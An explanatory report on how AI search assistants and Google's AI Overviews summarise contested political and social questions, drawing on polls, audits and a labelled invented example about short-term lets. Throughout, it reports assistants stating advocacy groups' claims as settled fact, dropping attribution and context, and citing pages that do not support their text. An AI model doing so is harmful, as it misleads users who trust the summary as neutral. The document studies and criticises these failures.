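# Chatbots as research assistants on contested topics: when a search summary presents one side as settled fact

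## How a chatbot turns a web search into an answer

A search assistant is a chatbot or search feature that looks up web pages and writes one answer from them, called a search summary, usually with links. Examples include ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity when they search the web, and Google's AI Overviews, the short texts above the ordinary results of a Google search. Many assistants also have a deep research mode that runs many searches over several minutes and writes a long report.

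Which pages the assistant reads matters far more for a contested question than for a museum's opening hours. A question is contested when informed people disagree about the facts, about values, or about both. Much of the web's material on such questions comes from people with a stake in the outcome. An advocacy source is a page that a party, campaign, lobby, pressure group or government publishes to win support for a position. Reporting is an account by a publisher that has no declared stake in the outcome, checks claims and seeks the other side's reply. Either can be right or wrong, but only readers of reporting can expect that someone looked for facts that don't fit the account.

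### How many people use these tools

Most Americans now see AI summaries in their search results, whether or not they want them. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed US adults from 24 to 30 August 2026, and 77% said they see these summaries at least sometimes. 59% said they see them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. In *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, Eddy (2026) notes that part of the rise may be people noticing the summaries more. A smaller share, 60% of adults, said in February 2026 that they read the summaries, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

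Getting news from a chatbot is much rarer. In the August 2026 survey, 15% of US adults did so at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never did (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Only 1% preferred to get their news that way. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, June 2026) found similar levels abroad, with weekly use for news at 10% across the countries it covers, up from 7% a year earlier. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest.

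The numbers are smaller still for elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for election information on 12 to 18 October 2026, a few weeks before the midterms. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com, reports that 76% of these users wanted candidates' positions on issues and 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read elsewhere. Campaigns write pages about both. The two percentages have a margin of error of 5.7 points because the group had 427 people.

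Other polls give higher numbers, partly because they asked different questions. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found that 15% of registered voters, polled on 5 to 10 May 2026, said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a poll of 1,000 people on 6 to 16 March 2026, 55.6% said they never use chatbots to learn about politics, which leaves more than 40% who do. That looks too high. The question asked people why they use chatbots and offered "never" as one of the answers, which may have led some non-users to name a reason.

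More people use ordinary search than chatbots to look up election information, and search results now include AI summaries. In the Caucus AI poll, 62% expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll conducted from 29 July to 10 August 2026, found that 37% of US adults go first to an internet search when they want to check a piece of election news, and 4% go first to a chatbot. *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a May 2026 newsletter piece from Anchor Change, cites Google's own count of 2.5 billion users for AI Overviews. It is unclear how many political searches return an AI Overview. For searches in general, *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) reports that the share of the same 12,000 queries producing one in the United States rose from 42% in 2024 to 67% in 2025.

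### From the question to the links

Suppose someone wants to know whether banning phones in schools improves grades. Researchers have published conflicting results, and people on both sides have written web pages about those results.

The wording of a question partly determines which pages a search returns. "Why do phone bans improve grades?" assumes that one side is right, and the pages that match it best are the ones that agree. Google acknowledges in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that its AI Mode, a chat-like form of Google Search, may answer differently when people ask why an iguana is a good pet and why it isn't. Aral and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which University of Washington researchers typed "beneficial effects of nicotine" into Google and got back a list of benefits, including better mood and concentration.

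The system then either searches the web or answers from what the model learned in training. An assistant in search mode does not always search, though people tend to assume it does. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, a 2025 study of such models' logs, reports that 24% of answers from OpenAI's GPT search models and 34% of those from Google's Gemini models involved no visit to a relevant site. Newer models have since replaced those, so the percentages are out of date, but a search is still not guaranteed. Search companies also decide which subjects get a summary. Aral and colleagues ran identical Covid queries in 2024 and 2025, and the share that produced an AI Overview rose from about 1% to 66%, so the change was on Google's side.

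When the assistant does search, it usually writes several queries of its own rather than using the user's exact question. Google calls this "query fan-out" in its guide for website owners and gives the example of a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. If it searched only for herbicides, the user might not learn that some gardeners avoid them. Similarly, a model answering a question about phone bans might search only for their benefits. The wording of a query can also skew the results. A search for "death tax", the name that opponents of the US estate tax prefer, will tend to find pages written by those opponents.

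The next step is retrieval, in which the system finds the pages it will read. Google's summaries use the same index and core ranking systems as its ordinary search, so a slant in the ranking can pass into the summary. Google acknowledges that AI Mode's answers may reflect the imbalance when the vast majority of web content on a topic takes one view. Several large news organisations also block the programs AI companies use to collect pages, mostly in a dispute over payment, and Anchor Change points out that assistants then find whatever remains open. Pressure groups want to be read, so they have little reason to block these programs. The problem is worst in a data void, a topic with few reliable pages, where a search returns whatever interested parties have published. Google said in March 2025 that it had limited AI Overviews on such searches.

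The assistant opens a handful of pages from this list, and different assistants choose quite different ones. In the 2025 log study, Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten sites per answer. One energetic campaign and its allies can run a good part of those ten sites. Deep research mode reads far more pages, which helps if the queries were varied, but if they all leaned the same way, the assistant mostly collects more pages that lean that way too.

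The system keeps the passages from each page that bear on the query. A page can most easily lose its label at this step, because the text that identifies it as advocacy is often elsewhere on the page or site, such as in the "About us" section, in the word "Opinion" above the headline, or in a line at the bottom about who paid for it. A paragraph of statistics from a campaign against phones in schools looks much like one from a newspaper. A passage's meaning can also get lost. In another of the University of Washington's examples, Google's AI text attributed a higher risk of infection and haemorrhage to women who had had an abortion, but the study behind the claim had found those risks in women who decided against one.

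The model then writes its answer, and it may or may not attribute each claim by saying in the sentence who makes it. "Phone bans raise test scores" and "A parents' group that campaigns for phone bans says they raise test scores" can both come from the same web page. The first is shorter and reads better, and a summary is supposed to be short, but it omits who made the claim. A link at the end of the sentence doesn't fix this, because readers would have to open it to find out, and they rarely do.

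The links in an answer cover only some of the pages a chatbot visits. For Sonar, the median gap between relevant sites visited and sites cited was five, so readers could see only part of what the answer rested on. In the same study, 92% of Gemini's answers had no citations. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* attributes such differences to the companies' design choices, which seems right given how much the products differed. A linked page also may not support the sentence it is cited for. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 audit, checked by clinicians, in which roughly 30% of the individual claims from even a top system lacked support. In their own experiment, links raised people's trust in an answer even when the links were wrong or invented. In the AP-NORC poll of summer 2026, 20% of US adults said they find it easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

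Asking a follow-up question is the most common thing people do with chatbots for news, named by 42% of users in the Reuters Institute report of June 2026. AI Mode carries the context of earlier questions into the next search so that follow-ups make sense. As a result, if the first answer framed phone bans as a success, the second may start from that view. A reader who suspects this can ask for the best case against the bans, which is roughly what Google advises.

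### One answer in place of a list

Aral and colleagues describe the change from ordinary search as a move from navigation, where a person chooses from a list of sources, to synthesis, where the person reads a single answer in one voice. A page of ranked links about phone bans might show an education ministry, a teachers' union, a newspaper and a university study, each under its own name. Someone who reads only the headlines can still see that there is a disagreement and who is involved. A summary can also convey this, but only if the model includes it.

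Ranked links were never neutral. An algorithm sets their order, people mostly look at the top ones, and a leading question brings up agreeable links just as it brings up an agreeable summary. But a summary may also leave out who said what, and so hide that the sources disagree. Across 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025, Aral and colleagues found that AI answers contained less varied information than traditional results in every category they examined, and linked more often to the thousand most visited websites. This supports the "one voice" description but doesn't establish bias, because they measured how much distinct information the results contained, not the range of viewpoints. Less variety may be an improvement when a question has one right answer.

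### Three kinds of disputed question

Whether an answer is fair depends on what sort of dispute it is about.

Sometimes the public dispute continues after the evidence is settled. For example, human activity is warming the climate. Informed people don't disagree about this basic point, so it isn't a contested question. A fair answer states the finding plainly and explains how scientists know. It can mention that some people reject the finding, and why, without presenting their rejection as a rival finding.

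Sometimes the evidence is unsettled, as it is on whether school phone bans affect grades. A fair answer then reports that studies conflict, includes the better ones from each side, and identifies who produced them. It may indicate which way the evidence leans, but should make clear that this is open to dispute.

Sometimes the disagreement is about values. No study could settle whether abortion should be legal, for example. A fair answer sets out the main positions in terms their supporters would accept and leaves the choice to the reader.

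People recognise the distinction between facts and values to some extent. In a summer 2026 AP-NORC poll, 77% of US adults said they rely on facts more than values when they think about climate change, while on abortion 49% said they rely more on facts and 49% more on values. But a single topic can raise questions of both kinds. Deciding what to do about the climate involves values as well as physics, and the risk of infection after an abortion, which Google's summary got backwards, is a matter of fact. A chatbot may have to address both kinds of question in one four-sentence answer.

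A one-sided answer gives points for only one side of a contested question, while false balance presents a well-established finding and a fringe view as equals. Google warns of a similar problem in AI Mode, which may make two things look equivalent when asked to compare them, even if they aren't. A fix for either error causes the other when applied to the wrong question. For example, an instruction to "always give both sides" improves answers about phone bans, which are contested, but creates false balance on well-established climate findings.

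The assistant has to work out whether a question is settled or contested, and much of the information it can use comes from the pages it has just retrieved. If they all agree, the question looks settled, but they may agree because the evidence is overwhelming or because they all come from the same campaign.

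## One advocacy post about a government policy, summarised as if it were reporting

This example is invented, including the ministry and the figures. A ministry proposes to limit short-term lets, which holidaymakers book by the night, to 90 nights a year so that landlords will offer more homes to long-term tenants. A landlords' association opposes the plan and posts an article on its website saying that the limit "will destroy 12,000 jobs" in businesses such as cleaning firms and restaurants. According to a note at the bottom, the number comes from a survey that 212 of the association's 1,900 members answered.

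In its own assessment, the ministry expects the limit to eliminate 1,000 to 3,500 jobs. A tenants' group says in a published statement that it expects rents to fall.

Someone asks a search assistant what the 90-night limit will do. The assistant reads only the association's post and answers:

> The 90-night limit on short-term lets will destroy 12,000 jobs, with cleaning firms and restaurants among the businesses most at risk. [link]

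### The errors in that sentence

The answer omits that the number comes from landlords, who would lose income under the limit. The landlords may be right, but their interest is a good reason to want a second opinion.

The summary has shortened "the association says it will" to "it will". This replaces a fact about the association, which anyone can check on its website, with a forecast about the economy, which nobody can check yet because the limit is still only a proposal.

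The answer also doesn't mention that the number comes from a survey, so a reader wouldn't know to ask how it was calculated. Only 11% of the members responded, and the landlords who expected to lose most had the strongest reason to reply. Suppose the association added up the job losses that those 212 members predicted and scaled the total up to its full membership. The 212 would then have predicted about 1,340 losses, and the other 10,660 would come from assuming that the 1,688 members who didn't respond would lose jobs at the same rate. If those members would lose none, the total would be about 1,340, which is inside the ministry's range.

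The answer leaves out the tenants' reply and the government's reasons for the limit. Without those reasons, the limit seems harmful and pointless. The user asked what the limit will do, which includes its effects on rents and housing as well as jobs. The answer covers only jobs because the association chose to write only about them.

The summary ends with a link instead of attributing its claims in the text. Readers would have to open the link and scroll down to find the note about the survey. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

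### Why a faithful summary can still mislead

The post supports everything in the bad answer. A common way to audit a search assistant is to compare each sentence with the page it cites, and the bad answer would pass.

The post proves that the association says the limit will destroy 12,000 jobs, but it is weak evidence that the limit will destroy them. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that we would be less likely to see it if the claim were false, and an association campaigning against the limit would probably publish an alarming number either way.

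Even a perfect summary also leaves out whatever its source left out. The landlords did not explain the ministry's reasons, and had no duty to. Readers on the association's website can at least tell from the name at the top of the page that there is another side.

Readers may also trust the chatbot more than they would trust the landlords. *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (Voitl and Roth, 2026) cites a small study from January 2026 in which many respondents worried about political bias in traditional news but saw chatbots as neutral. If those respondents are typical, a lobby benefits considerably when a chatbot repeats its claim without naming the lobby as the source.

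### Two better answers

An assistant that has read nothing except the association's post can still answer honestly:

> A landlords' association that opposes the proposed 90-night limit on short-term lets says the limit would destroy 12,000 jobs. The figure comes from a survey that 212 of the association's 1,900 members answered. This answer uses only the association's post, so it leaves out the ministry's reasons and any other estimates.

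This tells the user very little about what the limit will do, which is about right for one campaigner's post. It does identify the gap, so the user can look further. The answer still has a weakness, because 12,000 is the only number in it that measures an effect, and some readers will remember the number and forget the rest. It would be better for the assistant to treat the gap as a reason to search again. Once it has read the ministry's assessment and the tenants' statement, it can write this:

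> The ministry wants to limit short-term lets to 90 nights a year so that landlords offer more homes to long-term tenants. In its own assessment, it expects the limit to eliminate 1,000 to 3,500 jobs. A landlords' association that opposes the limit puts the loss at 12,000, based on a survey that 212 of its 1,900 members answered. A tenants' group that supports the limit expects rents to fall.

The answer attributes the ministry's estimate to the ministry, just as it attributes the landlords' estimate to the landlords, because a government that wants a policy has a reason to understate its downsides. "Landlords claim 12,000, but the real figure is 1,000 to 3,500" would also be one-sided, in the government's favour. The answer doesn't average the two estimates either, because nobody involved believes the average and there is no reason to think the truth lies in the middle.

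The second rewrite is more than three times as long as the bad answer, which is a drawback in a product people use because it is quick.

### What reporters and Wikipedia editors do

As reporters did long before chatbots, a reporter who received the association's post would normally name the association in the sentence reporting its claim, mention what it wants, ask how it arrived at 12,000, and call the ministry and a tenants' group for a reply. Many editors also prefer the plain verb "says", because "reveals" implies that a claim is true and "claims" suggests that it isn't. Party newspapers and partisan local-news sites can look like outlets that work this way, so readers can't reliably tell from a page's appearance whether anyone made those calls.

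The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to turn such habits into a checklist for AI assistants. Under the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), an answer should make clear which statements are opinions, attribute them accurately, and disclose its sources' affiliations or partisanship. Omitting an important viewpoint and implying a false balance both count as errors. Some AI developers also have their own rules for disputed questions.

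Wikipedia's policy on neutral point of view tells editors not to state opinions as facts in the encyclopedia's own voice. They should attribute an opinion to whoever holds it in the text itself, not only in a footnote. A forecast of job losses isn't exactly an opinion, but the policy treats seriously contested assertions the same way, so the sentence about 12,000 jobs was too strong. The policy also warns editors against the opposite mistake of presenting an uncontested fact as somebody's opinion. "Some scientists believe the planet is warming" makes that mistake.

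Attribution also affects who is answerable for a claim. A newspaper that prints an allegation in its own voice generally has to defend it. The Munich Regional Court applied a similar idea to search summaries in June 2026, when it issued a preliminary ruling that Google was liable for false statements in its AI Overviews. Voitl and Roth report that the court regarded the text as "independent, new, and substantial statements" rather than a display of links. The text in that case misstated what its sources said. Liability is harder to settle when an answer repeats a lobby's claim accurately, as in the constructed example, because the lobby did say it.

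### Real answers with the same faults

The American College of Pediatricians is an advocacy group, though its name sounds like that of a medical authority. It is separate from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional association for US paediatricians. Beers (2025), in *Anti-Transgender Disinformation in the Age of Algorithmic Search Summaries*, describes a Google search for "long-term effects of transitioning". Google's AI summary cited peer-reviewed studies, government agencies and universities, along with a post by the group titled "Transgender Interventions Harm Children". It used the post as a source for a line about possible mood swings, anxiety and depression, without attributing the view to anyone in the line itself.

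Beers, a declared supporter of transgender people's rights, calls the American College of Pediatricians one of the most radical sources of anti-LGBTQ+ disinformation in the United States. People who disagree with Beers about the medicine could still accept the point about attribution. Readers might easily have mistaken the group for the American Academy of Pediatrics, so even "according to the American College of Pediatricians" would not have been enough. The sentence also needed to say what the group campaigns for.

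Beers also looked at Google's summary for "how many trans people detransition", meaning how many return to identifying with the sex recorded at their birth. Its first sentence said that the rate is low but that there is "no definitive consensus". The only source for that sentence was a blog post by the Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine, which Beers describes as a partisan group opposed to transgender rights. Beers then tried 20 more queries about detransition rates. Google produced summaries for 18 of them, and every summary used sources that the society was sponsoring or had sponsored.

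Restricting the assistant to scientific journals would not have solved this. The first summary cited three peer-reviewed articles, and the society had paid to make two of them free to read. Beers considers it settled that few people detransition. If that is right, the summary created unwarranted doubt. The society disputes how much existing studies can show. Either way, readers had a reason to know that the summary's sentence about whether the question was disputed came from one side.

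In the third of Beers's cases, Google's summary for the query "is my child trans or confused" advised parents to find a therapist who specialises in gender identity. One source was a blog post from a Christian organisation, Unleash the Gospel, whose author recommended a therapist with a Christian perspective who would try to reverse the child's identification as transgender. In paraphrasing the post, the summary left out that purpose and the religious language that would have helped readers recognise where the advice came from. Something similar would happen if an assistant softened "will destroy 12,000 jobs" to "may lead to the loss of 12,000 jobs". The claim would sound more careful, and so more like reporting, but the number would still come from the same 212 landlords.

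In an older case, from May 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described *Climate: The Movie*, which disputes the established science of climate change, as a documentary offering "a different perspective". The merits it listed included exposing the motives of a "climate alarm industry" and featuring "prominent scientists". Haider (2024), in *AI-Powered Web Search Gives Climate Deniers and Conspiracy Theorists Free Rein*, points out that Copilot hadn't made any of this up. The answer linked to copies of the film, mostly positive user reviews and a foundation that distributes it. This made the answer look well sourced, but the links mostly led back to the film and its supporters. A fair answer would have stated that the film contradicts well-established findings.

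Haider noticed that Copilot's answers tended to improve when the subject had a Wikipedia article. One German climate-denial organisation had an article in German but not in English. Copilot largely repeated the organisation's description of itself when Haider used its English name, but called it a lobby organisation that spreads misinformation when Haider used its German name. These were spot checks, and Microsoft has since changed Copilot many times, but they fit the landlords' example, where reading pages from outside the association was enough to change the answer.

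### How often it happens

The best measurements come from two studies by public broadcasters. In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC sources where possible. BBC journalists who knew the subjects reviewed the answers and found significant problems in 51%, Tobitt (2025) reports in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*. One complaint was that assistants often ended with a short, unsourced conclusion of their own. Asked about Prime Minister Keir Starmer's promises to voters, Copilot concluded that he had offered "a comprehensive plan". Three of its four sources were BBC pages, so readers might have taken this as the BBC's verdict.

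The second study, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), was much larger. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "Who is the Pope?". Some 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They marked a problem as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

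45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The shares for the three faults closest to the landlords' example were as follows.

| Assistant | Sourcing | Opinion presented as fact | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24% | 8% | 10% |
| Copilot | 15% | 6% | 23% |
| Gemini | 72% | 6% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 6% | 10% |
| All four | 31% | 6% | 14% |

News coverage mostly quoted the 45% and the 31%, but neither is a good measure of advocacy presented as reporting. The sourcing column mainly counts answers whose links are missing or don't support the text, whereas the bad answer about short-term lets has a link that fully supports it. Gemini also raises the overall sourcing figure, which is 18% for the other three assistants together. The last two columns are more relevant. Including lesser problems, about 24% of all answers had some difficulty separating opinion from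 fact, and about 45% lacked some context.

Copilot did worst on context, at 23%, and reviewers at the Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested that this may have been because its answers were the shortest.

The reviewers found nearly all of the errors in the constructed answer. When a Canadian journalist asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot replied that the United States was charging its trading partners the equivalent of what they charged it. This was the White House's explanation, and several economists had refuted it, but Copilot presented it as fact. It did the same with a Czech politician's praise of NATO from an interview. In an answer about Chinese exports, it used an article based on a radio debate and gave only one of the two speakers' views. Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes without mentioning that the person was a cousin of US vice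 president JD Vance.

ChatGPT left out where a number came from, much like the assistant in the constructed example. It told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, or about one in nine. The researchers behind the figure had enough information to study only 29 of those events, and found an effect in 25 of the 29. By omitting this, ChatGPT made the finding look much weaker than it was.

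Sometimes an assistant attributed a view to the wrong party. Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT" accused Orbán of undermining democratic institutions, when SVT had only reported what critics said. An assistant would make the same mistake with the short-term lets if it read a newspaper article reporting the landlords' forecast of 12,000 job losses and wrote that the newspaper expects them. The forecast would then appear to have the newspaper's backing instead of only the landlords'.

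A summary that draws on both sides can still be unclear. When SVT asked why Ukraine can't join NATO, Perplexity mixed arguments from opposing sides of the war without making clear which side had made each one.

The broadcasters have a stake in these results because they compete with the assistants for readers, and in the same report they urge regulators to act. Their findings therefore need attribution, as the landlords' number does. As precautions, project teams hid the assistants' names and checked every significant problem for evidence. But deciding what counted as significant still took judgment, and the share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% between the groups of reviewers.

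The 6% figure for opinion presented as fact may also be too low for contested questions, because many of the 30 questions had simple factual answers that left little opinion to mislabel. Reviewers found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the World Cup and in 40% of answers about whether Orbán is a dictator. The broadcasters also told the assistants to use their own journalism where possible, and those that normally block AI companies lifted the blocks for the test. An ordinary user asking about a housing policy gives no such instruction, and the blocks are back in place.

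There were signs of improvement even in 2025. Among the answers BBC journalists reviewed, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second, and the share that presented opinion as fact fell from 12% to 3%. Part of the improvement may come from the questions. The second round's organisers had to choose them further in advance, which left out some of the fast-moving stories that are hardest for assistants.

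The models in the second round are now more than a year old, and the companies have replaced them. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), Advanced Television's report on an EBU event in Geneva, still quoted the 2025 figures in July 2026. A more recent test had better results. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) describes how the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically.

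The AI summaries above search results, which are the ones most people see, did worse in that test. The EBU study had left them out because Google often didn't show them for news questions. A false story is an easier test than the landlords' post because fact-checkers may already have published a correction for the assistant to find, while nobody can yet refute a forecast about jobs.

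## Which pages assistants find and cite: the 2026 US Senate races

The answer about short-term lets went wrong because the assistant had read only the landlords' page. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, measured which pages real assistants choose. They asked five AI models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the same question about each of the 35 US Senate races on each of the 18 days from 17 October to 3 November 2026. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model per race each day.

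An election is a good test of retrieval because a model's training ends well before polling day. The model has to look up the latest polls and news, and often the names on the ballot. Miyazaki and Thompson kept their question open-ended, so each model had to infer whether a voter asking about a Senate race wanted to know how to vote, what the candidates stand for or who is ahead.

### What the models searched for

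The assistants searched for different things. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and focused on positions. Grok searched more broadly, covering the candidates, the issues and how to vote.

Miyazaki and Thompson call this the model's first editorial decision, and it limits all the later ones. Claude rarely looked for the candidates' positions, but it may have included them in more than 6% of its answers, since it could have known some from training or found them in news stories.

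### What they cited

About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. Over half of Claude's citations were to news. It also cited Wikipedia and polls, but almost never a government or campaign site.

A campaign site is an advocacy source, so GPT relied on advocacy much more than Claude did. This isn't necessarily a fault. Like the landlords' post, a candidate's website is good evidence of what its owner says, but poor evidence of what the promises would cost or of the opponent's record. Whether a fifth is too much depends on whether GPT attributed claims to the campaign and treated both candidates' sites similarly, and citation counts can't show either.

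Among news outlets, GPT most often cited the Associated Press, Claude cited Yahoo, Gemini cited the US public broadcaster PBS, and Grok cited *The New York Times*. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls. A price of 70 cents on a candidate means that bettors see roughly a 70% chance of a win, but someone skimming a summary could mistake it for 70% of the vote.

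A larger audit of the same elections found far less use of campaign sites. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers 151,872 answers from seven products about 63 close races for the House, the Senate and governorships. Campaign sites made up 4.6% of the 1.57 million citations, local and regional news 17%, and national news 10.8%. The 4.6% is compatible with GPT's figure of one fifth because it is an average over seven products, and because the questions, taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions, also covered voting rules and controversies, for which campaign sites are less useful.

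The same audit included questions built on common attacks against Democratic candidates. On those questions, the share of citations going to reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18% to 4%, while local news rose to 31% and partisan outlets to 8.3%. Gardner attributes the shift to the questions, not the choice of product. Some of it is reasonable, because a local paper may cover an accusation from last week that an encyclopedia doesn't. But someone who has just heard an attack on a candidate could also use background, and the assistants cited fewer pages that provide it. Since all the attacks were on Democrats, the audit can't show whether questions attacking Republicans have the same effect.

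### How little the models overlapped

Miyazaki and Thompson also checked how far two models' sources matched when both answered one question on one day. For most pairs, the overlap was below 10%.

Jaccard similarity, a common measure of overlap, divides the number of pages that appear on both lists by the number of different pages on the two lists combined. Two lists of ten pages that share three contain 17 different pages, so their similarity is 3/17, or about 18%. If Miyazaki and Thompson used this measure, a figure under 10% means that two lists of ten had at most one page in common.

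Even one company's products can differ nearly this much. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 and compared Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and the answers of its Gemini 2.5 Flash model. The average similarity was 18% between AI Overviews and ordinary results, 16% between Gemini and ordinary results, and 11% between AI Overviews and Gemini. Randomness explains only some of this, since running the same query twice produced lists with a similarity of 78% for ordinary search, 66% for AI Overviews and 46% for Gemini.

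*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing and found that 37% of the websites the AI engines used did not appear in either one's results.

But ordinary search engines also return different results from one another. In a sample of 100 queries, Grossman and colleagues found that Google's results resembled Bing's even less than they resembled those of Google's own AI products. These differences mattered little while nearly everyone used Google.

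Someone who consults a single assistant sees one of several possible selections of information, and the answer doesn't show what the others would have included. Two neighbours could each ask an AI about their Senate race and get accurate answers, but one might learn who was ahead while the other learned where to vote and what the campaigns were promising.

Asking a second assistant takes a minute and will mostly turn up new pages, but they don't always offer new views. Yahoo republishes articles from AP, so Claude and GPT could cite different addresses for the same story, and two different pages can come from the same campaign. We can't tell from the overlap figures alone how often the models' answers disagreed.

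### Wikipedia, forums and official sites

Elections are an unusual subject, but *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader range of questions. It used 11,000 queries that people had typed into Google, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, including sports, religion and politics. The study compared ordinary Google results with AI Overviews, Perplexity's search and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, run with and without web search.

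Every system cited Wikipedia more than any other site. GPT with search cited it for 49% of queries and Perplexity for 58%. Wikipedia was already common in Google's ordinary results, appearing for 81% of the queries. The systems differed more in their use of social media and forums such as Reddit and Quora, which made up 13.4% of the sites in ordinary results, 8.5% in AI Overviews and 0.1% in GPT's answers.

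Huang and colleagues also estimated how much of an answer came from each page it cited, since a citation alone doesn't show this. They broke a sample of answers into single factual statements. For each statement, a language model then estimated the probability that each cited page contained a passage supporting it. They counted a page as over-represented if it supported the answer more than the other cited pages did on average.

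Wikipedia scored above average in all three systems, by 2.6 percentage points in GPT, 5.4 in AI Overviews and 9.6 in Perplexity. Forums and social media scored 22 points below average in AI Overviews, which means Google's summaries linked to these sites but took little from them. A reader who sees the links may therefore expect a wider range of voices than the text contains.

This is probably good for accuracy, since Wikipedia has rules on attribution and forums let anyone post anything. The estimates are rough, however. Pages under 200 words appeared heavily under-used, but this gap mostly disappeared when the researchers scored each page by the average of its passages instead of by its best match. A long page has more chances to contain a good match. Wikipedia articles are often long, so the same flaw may exaggerate their lead.

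The study's findings on style matter more for advocacy. All else being equal, pages with words such as "because" and "always" had more influence on the answers, while highly subjective pages had slightly less. "The limit will destroy 12,000 jobs because tourists will stay away" is therefore likely to have more influence than a post about how betrayed landlords feel. These are only correlations, and Huang and colleagues did not measure political slant.

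They also found that GPT used 40% fewer tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", when it searched the web than when it answered from memory. Some of that drop is justified, because a model needs to hedge less about a date it has looked up, but it is less welcome when the source is a forecast by an interested party. The queries date from around 2018, and most had factual answers. GPT-4o-mini is also long out of date, so the Senate study is a better guide to what current models cite on politics.

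The studies' findings on official sources differ. Huang and colleagues found that government and institutional sites made up 7% to 9% of the sites cited in every system, including ordinary search, although the AI systems made less use of government pages than of the other pages they cited. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini were less likely than ordinary search to retrieve government and educational sites. A quarter of GPT's citations on the Senate races were to government sites. The kind of question seems to matter a lot. Election offices publish the information people need to vote, but few government sites explain how a phosphorylated protein becomes active, one of the questions Grossman and colleagues used.

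### Google's summaries on politics

Grossman and colleagues' test included 1,000 debate questions, such as whether armies should use robots, whether to restrict meat-eating to reduce global warming, and whether to reform immigration laws. The answers depend partly on values, so a plain "yes" takes a side. In the test, 33.4% of AI Overviews summaries and 5.6% of Gemini answers opened with a yes or a no, or words to that effect.

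A summary that opens with "yes" may still give the other side further down, so 33.4% is not the share of one-sided answers. But a person in a hurry may read only the opening. The two products also differ markedly, even though Google makes both and AI Overviews use a lightweight Gemini model. This suggests that Google could change this pattern.

The researchers also asked "What is the politician [name] known for?" about every member of Congress and the runners-up in their last elections. Google produced an AI Overview for 93.8% of these queries, but for only 8.1% of queries about topics that were trending at the time. The ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) describes an Australian audit of more than 17,000 results from April to June 2025. The audit found summaries for nearly half of political and news searches. The fullest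 summaries were about political issues, the subjects on which campaigns publish most. These often had no prominent links beside the text, which would have made their claims the hardest for readers to trace.

On the questions about politicians, both AI products cited government sites such as congress.gov less often than ordinary search did. AI Overviews cited *The New York Times*, *Politico* and AP more often. Gemini, which cited none of 21 popular publishers that block Google's AI crawler, more often cited Fandom, which hosts fan-written encyclopedias, and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. Replacing a government page with a fan site is usually a loss, but replacing it with a newspaper article is not obviously one, because governments also have positions to defend.

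### What credibility ratings can and can't measure

Grossman and colleagues checked whether the AI products used worse sources about politicians by looking up each site's rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that grades news sources. They counted sites rated medium or low credibility as questionable.

| Product | Questionable rating | Of which low |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google search | 10.6% | 0.2% |
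| AI Overviews | 11.4% | 0.5% |
| Gemini | 15.0% | 0.6% |

The gap between AI Overviews and ordinary search is less than one source in a hundred. Only about half of the sources had a rating, so rating the rest could easily reverse the gap. Gemini's gap is larger and harder to dismiss, especially because its sources include Fandom and Grokipedia. In every row, almost all of the questionable sites have a medium rating, which is much better than a hoax site would get.

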